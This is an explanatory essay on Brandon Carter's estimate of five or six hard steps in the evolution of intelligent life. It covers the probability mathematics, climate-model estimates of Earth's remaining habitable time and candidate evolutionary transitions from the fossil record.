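# Brandon Carter's 2008 estimate of five or six hard steps in the evolution of intelligent life

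## Carter's 1983 argument and the mathematics of hard steps

In *Five- or six-step scenario for evolution?* (2008), the physicist Brandon Carter argued that the evolution of intelligent life on Earth depended on five or six changes so improbable that most Earth-like planets never complete them. He called these changes hard steps and counted five if life began on Earth or six if it began on Mars. He had earlier estimated one or two, but raised the number because newer climate models indicated a shorter habitable future for Earth.

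Both estimates compare the time evolution has taken to produce humans with the length of the habitable window. This window is the whole period, past and future, in which a planet can support that evolution. Both durations are billions of years (Gyr) long, and Carter started from the observation that they are oddly close to each other.

### The coincidence and the three cases

In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), Carter estimated that evolution had taken about 4 Gyr, to within a few tens of per cent. The Sun burns hydrogen steadily for about 10 Gyr, and he assumed Earth would stay habitable for that long. Humans therefore appeared roughly halfway through that period. The two timescales have no obvious connection. Evolution is slow because living systems are complicated, while stars age slowly because gravity is weak.

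Carter asked how long intelligent life would take to evolve on an average planet like Earth if nothing cut the process short. Biologists cannot calculate this time, so he considered three possibilities.

If intelligent life takes an average of, say, 0.1 Gyr to evolve, far less than the Sun's lifetime, it should have appeared while the Sun was young, but it did not. Carter could think of no particular reason for so long a delay. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) have since proposed, in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, that the delay occurred because Earth's surface took billions of years to become fit for humans.

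If the average is instead about equal to the Sun's lifetime, the observed date fits well, but two unrelated processes must take about the same time by coincidence. Carter thought this much less plausible in advance than either alternative, and worth taking seriously only if evidence ruled out both.

That left an average far longer than the Sun's lifetime, which seems hard to reconcile with humans already being here. Carter's explanation was an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only observe from places that produced observers. On most planets, the star dies before observers evolve. On the few where they evolve in time, they will usually have taken a good part of the time available, because evolving very early is even less likely. Observers should therefore find that their evolution took about as long as their star lasts, to within an order of magnitude,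 as humans do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, that without the selection effect, the date of our arrival would count against a very long average just as much as against a very short one.

Carter used the example of a barn that is losing wheat. The owner suspects either mice or rats, sets a trap and catches a mouse. If the trap is too small to hold a rat, the catch is no evidence that mice rather than rats are taking the wheat.

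Carter's argument does not give the future any influence over the past, though it is easy to misread that way. When he presented it, W. H. McCrea remarked that evolution seemed to have to anticipate a catastrophe. Carter replied that the future cut-off had played no part in our development as such. Such cut-offs prevent late civilisations from arising but do not affect the early ones. If all cut-offs were miraculously suspended, civilisations would eventually become far more common, and most of them would arise much later than ours did.

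Carter concluded that civilisations like ours are extremely rare. He called the evidence "rather strong" but conceded that a probabilistic argument cannot be conclusive.

Carter's argument is weakest in dismissing the middle case. Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević (2009), in *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium*, report an objection by the astrophysicist Mario Livio. A star's mass determines both its lifetime and its ultraviolet output, and ultraviolet light may affect how fast a planet builds up the oxygen and ozone that land life needs. If so, the two timescales are not independent. Ćirković and his co-authors add that supernovae and gamma-ray bursts can set evolution back, so neither timescale is fixed, and they ask how many powers of ten the middle case is supposed to cover. If belief is spread evenly over twenty powers of ten, a band one power wide gets a probability of 5 per cent, but the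 same band gets 25 per cent if the range is four powers. The middle case predicts the observed date about as well as the third case does, so the date cannot be used to choose between them, and the choice depends on how wide a range was allowed at the outset.

Another objection concerns the selection effect itself. Carter held that the existence of life on Earth reveals nothing about whether abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter, is easy or hard, because we had to find ourselves on a planet where it happened. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, replies that this mishandles old evidence, meaning evidence known before the hypothesis is framed. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) gives a historical version of the reply, in which Earth can represent all lifeless Earth-like planets because it was indistinguishable from them before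 life began. The same reasoning, applied to intelligence, would also count heavily against Carter's third case. It does not seem to succeed, because nobody picked Earth out for study before life began there. People study Earth because they live on it, and the barn owner's trap has the same defect.

### Hard steps and easy steps

If the average time is so long, something in evolution must be very slow. Carter calculated that strong natural selection, steadily directed towards humans, could have produced them tens of thousands of times faster. But selection favours whatever helps in present conditions, which shift unpredictably as climates change and other species evolve. He therefore treated each change needed for intelligence as a random event with a fixed chance of happening per unit of time. The chance is high for eyes, because even a crude light detector is useful almost anywhere. It is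 lower for wings (which intelligence apparently does not need), because rudimentary wings are usually a burden.

A hard step is a change needed for intelligent life whose average waiting time is much longer than the habitable window. An easy step is also needed, but happens quickly compared with the window once it is possible. Carter illustrated the difference with dice in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), the preprint of the 2008 paper. Throwing two sixes in a row is easy for someone with hundreds of throws and hard for someone with only a dozen. The average wait is 42 throws. A dozen throws produce two sixes in a row about one time in four, whereas 300 throws almost always do. Whether a step is hard therefore depends on how much time is available.

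Easy steps barely affect the odds, because they will happen anyway. What matters is n, the number of hard steps.

### The chance of finishing in time

If a hard step takes an average of a years to happen, where a is many billions, the chance that it happens within a much shorter time t is about t/a. Doubling t therefore roughly doubles the chance.

Now add a second hard step that cannot begin until the first is complete, and let the two average waits be a₁ and a₂. The first step happens within t with a chance of about t/a₁. When it does, it falls at a random moment in the period, so it leaves on average half of t for the second. The chance of completing both is therefore

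(t/a₁) × (t/2a₂) = t²/(2a₁a₂).

The same reasoning extends to n steps in a fixed order and gives

P(t) ≈ tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ),

where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The chance grows as t to the power n. With one hard step, doubling the time doubles the chance of success; with six, it multiplies the chance by 64.

In 1983 Carter simplified the problem by treating the steps as independent, with no required order. *Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?* points out that this leaves the power of t unchanged but omits the division by n!, so his probability of success was too high if the steps must occur in order. The correction, a factor of 720 for six steps, does not affect the timing.

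Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) note in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that cancer researchers introduced the same model in 1953. A cell turns cancerous only after several mutations, each with an expected wait much longer than a lifetime, yet about 40 per cent of people develop cancer because a human body contains some 30 trillion cells. Observations of cancer have confirmed the model's power law, typically with six or seven hard mutations. But researchers know of only one planet where intelligent life evolved, and they cannot observe the planets where it failed to.

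### Why hard steps come out evenly spaced

Each step's average wait is so long that its chance of happening is practically the same in every equal stretch of the window, whose length is τ. Among planets that complete all n steps within the window, any set of n dates in the right order is therefore as likely as any other. The difficulties of the steps affect how many planets succeed, but they scale the probability of every possible set of dates by the same factor, which cancels when only the successful planets are considered.

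So the dates behave like n points dropped at random on a line of length τ and numbered from left to right. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces: the wait for each step, plus the time left over after the last. Nothing distinguishes one piece from another. (Bend the line into a circle, treat the join as one more random point, and the symmetry is plain.) Each piece therefore averages τ/(n + 1), and the r-th step comes on average at

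rτ/(n + 1).

The full distribution follows from the same picture. For the r-th step to fall at time t, r − 1 points must land before t, each with chance t/τ, and n − r points must land after it, each with chance (τ − t)/τ. Counting the ways to assign the points to those places gives the probability density

p(t) = n! / [(r − 1)! (n − r)!] × t^(r − 1) × (τ − t)^(n − r) / τ^n.

Lingam and Loeb (2018), in *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life*, give the formula in this form. Carter's preprint has t − τ in place of τ − t, which would make the probability negative whenever n − r is odd, but his averages are correct.

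Suppose two hard steps have average waits of 100 and 10,000 Gyr, on planets with a window of 6 Gyr. The first step has a 6 per cent chance of happening in that window and the second a 0.06 per cent chance. The chance of success is about 1.8 in 100,000, which is half the product of these chances because the steps must happen in order. On the planets that succeed, each step takes 2 Gyr on average and 2 Gyr remain, even though the second step is a hundred times harder than the first. If the second step's average wait were a million Gyr, success would be a hundred times rarer, but these averages would still be 2 Gyr. Individual planets vary widely around them, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 Gyr, so the steps will rarely be evenly spaced in a single planet's history.

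Bostrom tells the story of a princess in a tower behind five combination locks. Each suitor has one hour to open them all by blind trial and error, and dies if he fails. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. The first suitor to get through spent 0.006 and 0.093 hours on the two easy locks, close to their usual times, and 0.248, 0.276 and 0.319 hours on the other three. Nobody could tell from the last three figures which lock was the 100-hour one. Hanson and colleagues give the general rule that easy steps keep their ordinary durations, while the rest of the time is split equally, on average, between each of the hard steps and the time left before the deadline.

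Lingam and Loeb credit the economist Robin Hanson with first stressing this even spacing. In a blog post, *New Hard Steps Results*, Hanson reports that the statistician David Aldous has extended the result to branching trees of possible paths, where several processes compete to happen first. The even spacing therefore holds even if evolution could have taken more than one route.

### Why a 10 Gyr window allowed only one or two steps

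The time left after the last step is one of the n + 1 equal pieces, so an astronomer can use it to estimate n without knowing what the steps were. If many hard steps had to fit into the window, the last should fall close to its end. In 1983 the window seemed to be 10 Gyr long, with the Sun about halfway through it, which left some 5 Gyr.

The table applies the distribution above to that window. The last two columns compare how well each number of steps predicts the date of our arrival, with one hard step set at 1. The first of these columns uses 5 Gyr, the halfway point, and the second uses Carter's figure of 4 Gyr.

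| Hard steps (n) | Average time left (Gyr) | Relative likelihood, arrival at 5 Gyr | Relative likelihood, arrival at 4 Gyr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.003 |

Carter judged one or two hard steps quite consistent with the evidence and thought the fit worsened rapidly from three upwards. The lower limit of one came from the three-case argument, which needs at least one hard step to make the average time so long. The upper limit is less firm than he suggested. Three steps fit only moderately worse than two, and a single arrival date cannot exclude them, though ten would fit much worse.

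According to Ćirković and colleagues, Patrick Wilson objected in 1994 that Carter's reasoning implies humans arrived improbably early. The table also shows that this would be true with many hard steps, but that with only one, half of all successes fall in the first half of the window.

Intelligent life could be rare even if its evolution required few hard steps. Carter noted that a single step would be enough to leave us alone in the galaxy if it took, on average, more than ten billion times the Sun's lifetime to occur, and nothing known about evolution ruled out such a long wait.

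The result surprised Carter. The fossil record had suggested steady advance to him, with a development such as the placenta every hundred million years or so, and he had expected n to be at least several tens. On a 10 Gyr window, thirty hard steps would leave an average of only about 0.3 Gyr remaining. He considered two explanations. The first was that most of those developments were easier than they looked, or were unnecessary, since a civilisation might equally have arisen among egg-laying animals. The second was that the window was much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, because some unforeseen overheating or overcooling would end Earth's habitability soon after the present. He called the second explanation ad hoc and preferred the first.

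## From Earth's remaining habitable time to a number of steps

Climate modellers have since traced the shorter window that Carter dismissed as ad hoc to the Sun's slow brightening. As the Sun burns hydrogen, its core grows denser and fusion speeds up. According to Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, sunlight at Earth will be about 9 per cent stronger in 1 Gyr and 20 per cent stronger in 2 Gyr. Complex life will probably not survive such strong sunlight for long, although the Sun will still have billions of years of hydrogen left.

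### Starvation or overheating

A brighter Sun can kill plants by overheating them or by starving them of carbon dioxide (CO₂), and which comes first depends on how strongly rock weathering responds to warmth. Volcanoes release CO₂. Rain dissolves some of it and reacts with silicate rocks, and rivers carry the products to the sea, where they settle as carbonate. Seafloor sinking into the mantle eventually returns the carbon to the volcanoes. Rocks weather faster in a warm climate, so extra heat draws CO₂ out of the air and weakens the greenhouse effect.

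This cycle regulates Earth's temperature like a thermostat. If it responds strongly to warming, Earth stays cool as the Sun brightens, but plants run out of CO₂. If it responds weakly, plants keep their CO₂, but Earth overheats. In both cases, plants die, and so do the animals that live on them.

In 1982 James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated that Earth would remain habitable for only another 0.1 Gyr. They calculated that by then CO₂ would have fallen below 150 parts per million (ppm), which they took as the minimum for C3 plants, the group that makes up most vegetation. In *The life span of the biosphere revisited* (1992), Caldeira and Kasting pointed out that C4 plants, such as maize and sugar cane, can live on less than 10 ppm. With that lower limit, plants in their model survive another 0.9 Gyr if CO₂ runs out first, or 1.5 Gyr if heat kills them first.

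Carter took his figure of about 1 Gyr from this paper. He described it as the time until the ageing Sun makes Earth "too hot", but it is much closer to the time until plants run out of carbon dioxide. Using the time until overheating would have given him noticeably fewer hard steps.

### From one billion years to five or six steps

Equal spacing puts the last step, on average, n/(n + 1) of the way through the window. If E is the time elapsed and R the time remaining, the window is E + R, and

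E/(E + R) = n/(n + 1), which gives n = E/R.

The number of hard steps, n, is roughly the elapsed time divided by the remaining time. Carter assumed that about five sixths of a 6 Gyr window had passed, leaving 1 Gyr, so n = 5/1 = 5. If 1.5 Gyr remain before Earth overheats, as Caldeira and Kasting estimated, n = 5/1.5 ≈ 3.3.

Carter wrote that the best fit was "perhaps" six steps, within a range of about 4 to 8. In a 6 Gyr habitable window, four steps would leave an average of 1.2 Gyr of habitable time, and eight would leave 0.67 Gyr. His range therefore allows for an error of only a few hundred million years in the climate estimate of the remaining time.

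Six is a reasonable reading of the same numbers. Instead of matching the average, one can compare likelihoods, as for the 10 Gyr window. If intelligence appears at a fraction f of the window, the likelihood of that date is

n × f^(n − 1).

At f = 5/6, the likelihood is 5 × (5/6)⁴ = 2.41 for five steps and 6 × (5/6)⁵ = 2.41 for six. The two values are exactly equal because going from five steps to six multiplies the likelihood by 6/5 and then by 5/6. The date of our arrival therefore doesn't favor either number. Carter's preference for six also rested on the fossil record.

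### How little one date can settle

By the same formula, the evidence only weakly favours five or six steps. Four steps are 4 per cent less likely, eight are 7 per cent less likely, and a single step is less likely by a factor of 2.4. Carter himself warned against taking the match too seriously. With six steps in 6 Gyr, the average gap between steps is 0.86 Gyr. The standard deviation of each step's date ranges from 0.74 Gyr for the first and last to 1.05 Gyr for the middle two, so a typical step could easily fall at its neighbour's expected date.

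Waltham (2017), in *Star Masses and Star-Planet Distances for Earth-like Habitability*, calculated how many hard steps are compatible with the time at which intelligence emerged. He assumed that it emerged 4 Gyr into a 5 Gyr window. With n hard steps, the chance of it emerging that early or earlier is 0.8ⁿ. This falls below 2.5 per cent only beyond 16 steps, so his 95 per cent range is 1 to 16. Using Carter's fraction of five sixths instead of 0.8 would extend the range to 20.

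Waltham then added a second date, taking life to have appeared within 0.7 Gyr of the first liquid water, and assumed that the origin of life was the first hard step. Four steps fit both dates almost perfectly, three to six fit well, and the upper limit fell to 12. Other plausible dates gave quite different results. With only 0.5 Gyr of habitable time remaining and life starting within 0.2 Gyr, the best count rose to seven. With 1.5 Gyr remaining and no accepted trace of life before 1.9 Gya, the allowed range shrank to 2 to 4. He concluded that the evidence does not constrain the number well, and used four as a best guess.

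Even the limit of 12 is too strict. Waltham combined the two dates by multiplying their significance levels, and rejected any count whose product fell below 5 per cent. But when the model is correct, the product of two independent levels falls below 5 per cent about one time in five. Correcting for this raises the upper limit back to 16.

Calculating the probability of each number of hard steps, rather than a range, also requires a prior, which sets how plausible each number was beforehand. Simpson (2016), in *The longevity of habitable planets and the development of intelligent life*, tried two priors for intelligent life arising 80 per cent of the way through the habitable window. One gives every number of steps, n, equal weight, and the other weights each in proportion to 1/n. He found no strong evidence against a single hard step with either prior.

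If n has no upper limit, the equal prior gives one step a probability of 4 per cent, and four and five steps 8 per cent each. The 1/n prior gives one step 20 per cent. One step is the most probable count under this prior whatever the date, because the 1/n cancels the n in the likelihood and leaves f^(n − 1), which is always largest at n = 1. At Carter's fraction of five sixths, his range of 4 to 8 gets about a third of the probability under either prior. The equal prior puts most of the rest above eight, whereas the 1/n prior puts most of it below four.

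Simpson also compared a model with exactly one hard step to a model in which n can vary. The date was about twice as likely under the best value of n as under one step. But an adjustable number almost always improves the fit a little, and the one-step model scored slightly better on the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure that penalizes this flexibility.

He then asked whether hard steps are needed to explain why intelligence arrived late. Carter treated the habitable window as fixed, but planets may differ enormously in how long they stay habitable. Mars probably kept its surface water for only a small part of the Sun's life. Suppose that intelligence always takes 4 Gyr to evolve and that most planets become uninhabitable sooner. Observers can then arise only on the few planets that stay habitable for longer than 4 Gyr, and if long windows are rare enough, most of those planets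 will not stay habitable for much longer than that. Their observers would appear near the end of the window even though their evolution required no luck.

This works only if the number of planets falls steeply as the window gets longer. If it falls as the cube of the length, the average observer has a window of 8 Gyr, and 36 per cent of observers have one of 5 Gyr or less, so Earth would be unremarkable. Nobody knows whether the number of real planets falls this way.

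Simpson must also explain why evolution would be reliably slow. He suggests that observers need large bodies to carry large brains, and that body size increases gradually, with the mass of the largest organisms doubling about every 55 million years. The fossils of large animals fit that trend, but the sizes of early organisms are poorly known, and a trend on Earth cannot show that size increases at the same rate on other planets. His alternative remains possible, and if it is right, observers could appear late in a planet's history without any hard steps.

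### Why newer models give plants more time

For three decades, most studies put the remaining time near 1 Gyr. For example, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues assumed 0.8 to 1.3 Gyr in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021). The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them shared assumptions about plants and weathering. Haqq-Misra and Wolf point out that many also shared a family of simple climate models.

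Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, changed the assumptions about both. Caldeira and Kasting had assumed that about 14 °C of warming multiplies the rate of weathering by 2.7. Most recent data suggest that it takes 30 to 40 °C, which makes the thermostat much less responsive. Plants speed up weathering because their roots and decaying remains enrich the soil with CO₂, so weathering slows when plants begin to starve. In the model, this slowdown halts the fall in atmospheric CO₂ about 1.1 Gyr from now and reverses it for a time, and the surviving plants eventually die of heat rather than starvation.

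Graham and colleagues also widened the limits for plants, lowering the minimum CO₂ for C4 plants from 10 to 2.9 ppm and raising the maximum temperature from 50 to 65 °C. The higher temperature limit is based partly on a grass from hot ground that stays healthy through weeks of daily ten-hour exposures to 65 °C at its roots, but only if it hosts a particular fungus carrying a particular virus. The same partnership has also protected tomatoes. A limit of 65 °C is generous for vegetation in general, but returning to 50 °C would shorten the estimate of Earth's remaining habitable time by only a few hundred million years.

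If the thermostat responds only weakly to temperature, plants last another 1.6 to 1.86 Gyr. Part of the gain comes from the lower CO₂ limit, which raises the earlier estimate from 0.9 to 1.3 Gyr even with Caldeira and Kasting's weathering. But one recent study of clays supports a sensitive thermostat, and at one extreme of the parameters that Graham and colleagues tested, plants run out of usable CO₂ in about 0.55 Gyr.

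Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, added seafloor weathering and random variation in volcanic outgassing to this model. Rocks on the seafloor also absorb CO₂, and if they do so much faster as the climate warms, plants run out of CO₂ about 0.3 Gyr earlier, in some 1.5 Gyr. When the simulations combined this strong seafloor weathering with varying outgassing, plant life ended within 0.8 Gyr in fewer than 1 per cent of runs with small variations and in 84 per cent of runs with the largest.

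Zhu and colleagues' title overstates these results. The variations that best match reconstructions of the past billion years lie between the two extremes and cause a sizeable share of early extinctions. For variations consistent with the past, they say only that the chance of falling below 1 Gyr is under 50 per cent. But their model exaggerates the danger at the high end because it often lets volcanic output drop almost to zero.

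Haqq-Misra and Wolf replaced the simple climate calculation with a three-dimensional model, which can represent clouds, winds and the water cycle. Their model warms less than the older ones as the Sun brightens. They considered two extremes of weathering rather than simulating it. If weathering regulates temperature perfectly, Earth stays at 15 °C and CO₂ falls to 10 ppm in 1.35 Gyr, 2.9 ppm in 1.64 Gyr and 1 ppm in 1.84 Gyr. If weathering doesn't regulate temperature at all, CO₂ stays at today's level and the average temperature reaches 50 °C in 1.68 Gyr and 65 °C in 1.87 Gyr.

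These dates are less exact than they look. Interpolating between the model's snapshots at 1, 1.5 and 2 Gyr reproduces all five, and without a thermostat the planet warms from 36 to 75 °C between 1.5 and 2 Gyr. The 1 ppm limit is also tentative. Haqq-Misra and Wolf chose it because cacti and similar plants recycle their own CO₂ and some water plants use dissolved bicarbonate, but they had no measurements of how little CO₂ either group can survive on.

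### Which deadline counts

Carter's argument depends on the last date at which intelligent life could still evolve, and plants may survive past that date. Waltham notes that animals probably cannot live above 60 °C, which would make the deadline slightly earlier than the one set by the 65 °C limit.

The loss of oxygen could bring the end of Earth's habitable time forward much further. Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, estimated that oxygen will stay above 1 per cent of its present level for only another 1.08 ± 0.14 Gyr. Large animals need far more oxygen than that, so on this estimate n would be about four. But they used one of the simple climate models that seem to overstate warming, and the old limits for plants. A new calculation might put the loss of oxygen later as well.

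The loss of the oceans sets an outer limit on Earth's habitable time, but three-dimensional models differ widely on its timing. One puts the start of runaway evaporation about 1.1 Gyr away, and another about 2.2 Gyr. Graham and colleagues report that, with nearly the same sunlight and CO₂ about a billion years from now, the first model gives an average temperature of 62 °C and a model related to the second gives 34 °C. If the hotter model is right, most of the habitable time that the newer studies have added disappears.

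Evolution could instead delay the deadline. C4 plants appeared only 24 to 35 million years ago and have since evolved independently at least 62 times. A forecast made before then would have set the CO₂ limit far too high. The 2026 *White Paper on Phototrophic Biosignatures* notes that today's forecasts take their limits from present-day reference plants with a single way of fixing carbon, and it calls for models that include others.

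### What the longer times do to the count

The table applies the two formulas above to an elapsed time of 4.5 Gyr, roughly the age of Earth. The results are new calculations, but Graham and colleagues make the same division with 4.4 Gyr elapsed and also get 2.4 for their longest lifetime. The last column gives the likelihood of our arrival date under the best whole number of steps, divided by its likelihood under six steps.

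| Time remaining (Gyr) | Basis | n = elapsed/remaining | Best whole number | Advantage over six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Sun's hydrogen | 0.9 | 1 | 7.0 |
| 1 | Carter's 2008 figure | 4.5 | 5 | 1.02 |
| 1.35 | Haqq-Misra and Wolf, CO₂ at 10 ppm | 3.3 | 4 | 1.1 |
| 1.86 | Graham and colleagues, longest lifetime | 2.4 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | Carter's threshold for two steps | 2.3 | 3 | 1.5 |

Carter wrote in 2008 that two steps would be a better estimate than five or six if the remaining time turned out to be 2 Gyr or more. None of the newer estimates for plants quite reaches 2 Gyr, but he could have set a lower threshold. With 4.5 Gyr elapsed, two steps become a better estimate than six once the remaining time exceeds 1.4 Gyr, and better than five once it exceeds 1.6 Gyr. Most of the newer estimates exceed both thresholds.

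With 1.86 Gyr remaining, three steps fit best, but they make the date of humanity's appearance only 1.4 times as likely as six steps do and 1.2 times as likely as five. The earlier revision of the remaining time, from 5 Gyr to 1 Gyr, was much stronger evidence. Six steps make the date one-seventh as likely as one step does if 5 Gyr remain, but about twice as likely if 1 Gyr remains. The two make it almost equally likely if 1.86 Gyr remain.

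## Which events Carter counted, and whether environmental change explains their timing

The date of humanity's arrival is not enough to choose between three, five and six hard steps. But equal spacing applies to the earlier steps too, so dates from the fossil record can also be compared. Carter took this argument from a 1998 manuscript by Hanson and used it to support a count of six.

### The six candidates

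In 1983 Carter suggested two possible hard steps, the origin of the genetic code and the final development of the human brain. In 2008 he kept these as the first and last steps and added four between them from a list by the palaeontologist J. William Schopf. The first of these four is the appearance of cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight and release oxygen. The second is the appearance of eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals, plants and fungi. The third is sexual recombination, which reshuffles genes and so, Carter argued, lets large populations evolve much faster. The fourth is the appearance of large multicellular animals.

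The table compares Carter's dates with the model's average dates for six steps in a window that opened 4.5 Gya and closes 1 Gyr from now. The last column gives later estimates that Lingam and Loeb collected. Dates are in Gya unless marked otherwise.

| Step | Carter's date | Model's average | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | too early to date | 3.7 | at least 3.7, perhaps 4.1 |
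| Cyanobacteria | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.9 to 3.8 |
| Eukaryotes | 1.8 to 2.5 | 2.1 | 1 to 2, with some older claims |
| Sexual recombination | 1.2 | 1.4 | probably as old as eukaryotes |
| Large animals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Humans | now | 0.2 Gyr ahead | now |

Carter's dates fit the model well. The largest mismatch, for cyanobacteria, is 0.6 Gyr, which is less than the model's standard deviation of 0.9 Gyr for that step. But several of the dates are doubtful. Carter wrote that the gaps between steps range from 0.6 to 1.3 Gyr, which is true only if eukaryotes appeared 2.5 Gya. If they appeared 1.8 Gya, the gap before them grows to 1.7 Gyr. The case for the early date came from molecular fossils in 2.7-billion-year-old rocks, and Fischer, in *Life before the rise of oxygen*, reports that this discovery has come into question.

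Sexual recombination is the weakest entry. The last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes probably reproduced sexually already, so Carter's third and fourth steps may be a single step. Mills and colleagues merge the two in their survey of published lists and credit Carter with only four distinct steps. (They also give him no separate entry for photosynthesis, although cyanobacteria are second on his list.)

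Carter found further support in the geological time scale, which divides Earth's history into four eons. The two middle eons, the Archaean and Proterozoic, are roughly twice as long as the Hadean before them and the Phanerozoic after them, so he rejected a count of four hard steps, one per eon. Counting one step for each short eon and two for each long one gives six.

Carter's own model gives little reason to reject four hard steps. The eons last about 0.5, 1.5, 2.0 and 0.5 Gyr. With the 1 Gyr he assumed was left, they make five intervals with a standard deviation of about 0.6 Gyr. Four random hard steps would typically produce more scatter, about 0.9 Gyr. The start of the Phanerozoic is also when large animal fossils become common, so it repeats Carter's date for animals and does not independently confirm it.

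In Carter's two-step alternative, life and photosynthesis arise easily, and the hard steps are eukaryotes and humans. If Earth stays habitable for another 2 Gyr, the two steps would fall on average 2.3 and 0.2 Gya, close to the actual dates. Lingam and Loeb note that the first large rise in oxygen, 2.1 to 2.4 Gya, would fit the earlier date even better.

### Other lists

Watson (2008), in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life*, preferred four steps, though he allowed for any number below ten. McCabe and Lucas (2010), in *On the origin and evolution of life in the Galaxy*, tested seven transitions that biologists had proposed as turning points in how organisms store and pass on information. The fit was poor because the first three happened within 0.5 billion years. When McCabe and Lucas merged those three into one, the five steps fitted best. Seven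 would fit about as well only if evolution began some 6 billion years ago, before the Solar System existed.

Lingam and Loeb also settled on five steps: life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, complex multicellular organisms and humans. Their dates all fall within about 0.1 Gyr of the model's averages, but they looked for important transitions about 0.9 Gyr apart, so a good fit was almost certain. For photosynthesis, they chose 2.7 Gya from estimates ranging from 1.9 to 3.8 Gya.

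They also question whether humans are the last step. If humans are the fifth and 2 Gyr remain, the formula for equal spacing gives a total of about six steps, leaving one to come. They mention artificial superintelligence as a possibility but note that it would follow humans far too soon to fit steps about a billion years apart. A more serious problem with the inference is that equal spacing holds only among planets that complete every step, and our existence shows only that Earth completed the steps leading to us.

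The eight lists that Mills and colleagues surveyed contain between two and ten steps, and only the origin of life and the origin of humans appear in all eight.

### Did life begin too quickly?

Carter's choice between five and six hard steps depends on the origin of life. If it was a hard step, it should have taken about 0.8 Gyr, but the evidence increasingly suggested that life appeared on Earth much sooner after conditions became suitable. One explanation is that abiogenesis is easy, in which case it isn't counted, the time available for hard steps starts only after the Hadean, and five remain. The other is that life took most of a billion years to begin on Mars and then reached Earth by meteorite, in which case there are six.

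Carter took the second idea from the physicist Paul Davies, who set it out in *Does Life's Rapid Appearance Imply a Martian Origin?* (2003). Mars escaped the giant collision that formed the Moon, cooled faster than Earth, and had less water for later impacts to turn into sterilising steam. Davies supposed that Mars was habitable by 4.5 Gya and that life was established on Earth by 3.9 Gya. Life then had 0.6 Gyr to start on Mars but only about 0.1 Gyr on Earth. A single hard step is therefore six times as likely to have happened on Mars, and if abiogenesis required two hard steps, it is 36 times as likely to have happened there.

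The conflict between a hard origin of life and a start on Earth within 0.1 Gyr is milder than the "serious contradiction" Davies saw. With six hard steps in a 5.5 Gyr window, the first falls within 0.1 Gyr about one time in ten, and within 0.6 Gyr about one time in two. A Martian origin improves the fit by a factor of five, but it assumes that life existed on Mars, and nobody has found life there.

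The journey from Mars to Earth is plausible. In *Could life have been transferred from Mars to Earth?*, Davis, Horner and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 particles leaving Mars in each of four scenarios, and the fastest reached Earth within a decade. To get enough hits, they enlarged Earth's radius to a million kilometres in the simulation. At Earth's true size, only one to four particles in each scenario would have hit it in 10 million years, but a large impact on Mars throws out enormous numbers of rocks. They also exposed bacterial spores to ultraviolet light, but for only 16 days, much less than even the shortest journey.

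Newer evidence has moved the origin of life even earlier. A 2024 genetic study dated the last common ancestor of all living things to about 4.2 Gya, only 0.2 Gyr after Earth's oceans formed. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, used this date to compare fast and slow abiogenesis. He allowed for the selection effect, since a late start would have left no time for observers to evolve. If life took a time t to appear in a window of length τ, the odds in favour of fast abiogenesis are at least

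τ/(2t) = 5.3/(2 × 0.204) ≈ 13 to 1.

If life began on Mars, they are about 9 to 1, because Mars would have had oceans for at most 0.3 Gyr by then.

These odds depend on how Kipping treated everything after the origin of life. He gave the evolution of intelligence a single rate, so in the slow case the whole history has two hard steps, hence the 2 in the formula. Carter's list has five hard steps after the origin of life. Fitting all six into the window pushes the first one earlier, so an early start is less surprising. Repeating the calculation with five later steps reduces the odds to about 5 to 1 for Earth and 3 to 1 for Mars. The early date favours Carter's five steps over his six, but not decisively.

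The date itself is also uncertain. According to *Origin & Evolution of Life* (2026), the early part of the family tree used to estimate it lies between the Moon-forming impact 4.52 billion years ago and some enigmatic structures in rock 3.35 billion years old, a gap of more than a billion years.

### Waiting for oxygen

All these counts assume that each step could happen as soon as the one before it was complete. The main reason to doubt this is that large animals need far more oxygen than the air contained for most of Earth's history. If they could not evolve until oxygen rose, the late appearance of animals and humans may have little to do with improbable steps.

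Carter considered this objection in 2008. If oxygen rose for purely physical reasons and the window for intelligence opened less than 1 Gyr ago, then with about 1 Gyr remaining, the ratio of elapsed to remaining time is about one, which brings back his original estimate of one or two steps. But he thought it difficult to explain the date of the rise on physical grounds, and replied that life had produced the oxygen. Cyanobacteria released it, and it built up when dead organisms were buried before their carbon could recombine with it. Following Schopf, he suggested that sex had led to a greater variety of organisms, which buried more carbon. On this account, the rise in oxygen was an immediate consequence of a hard step, so the full window still applied.

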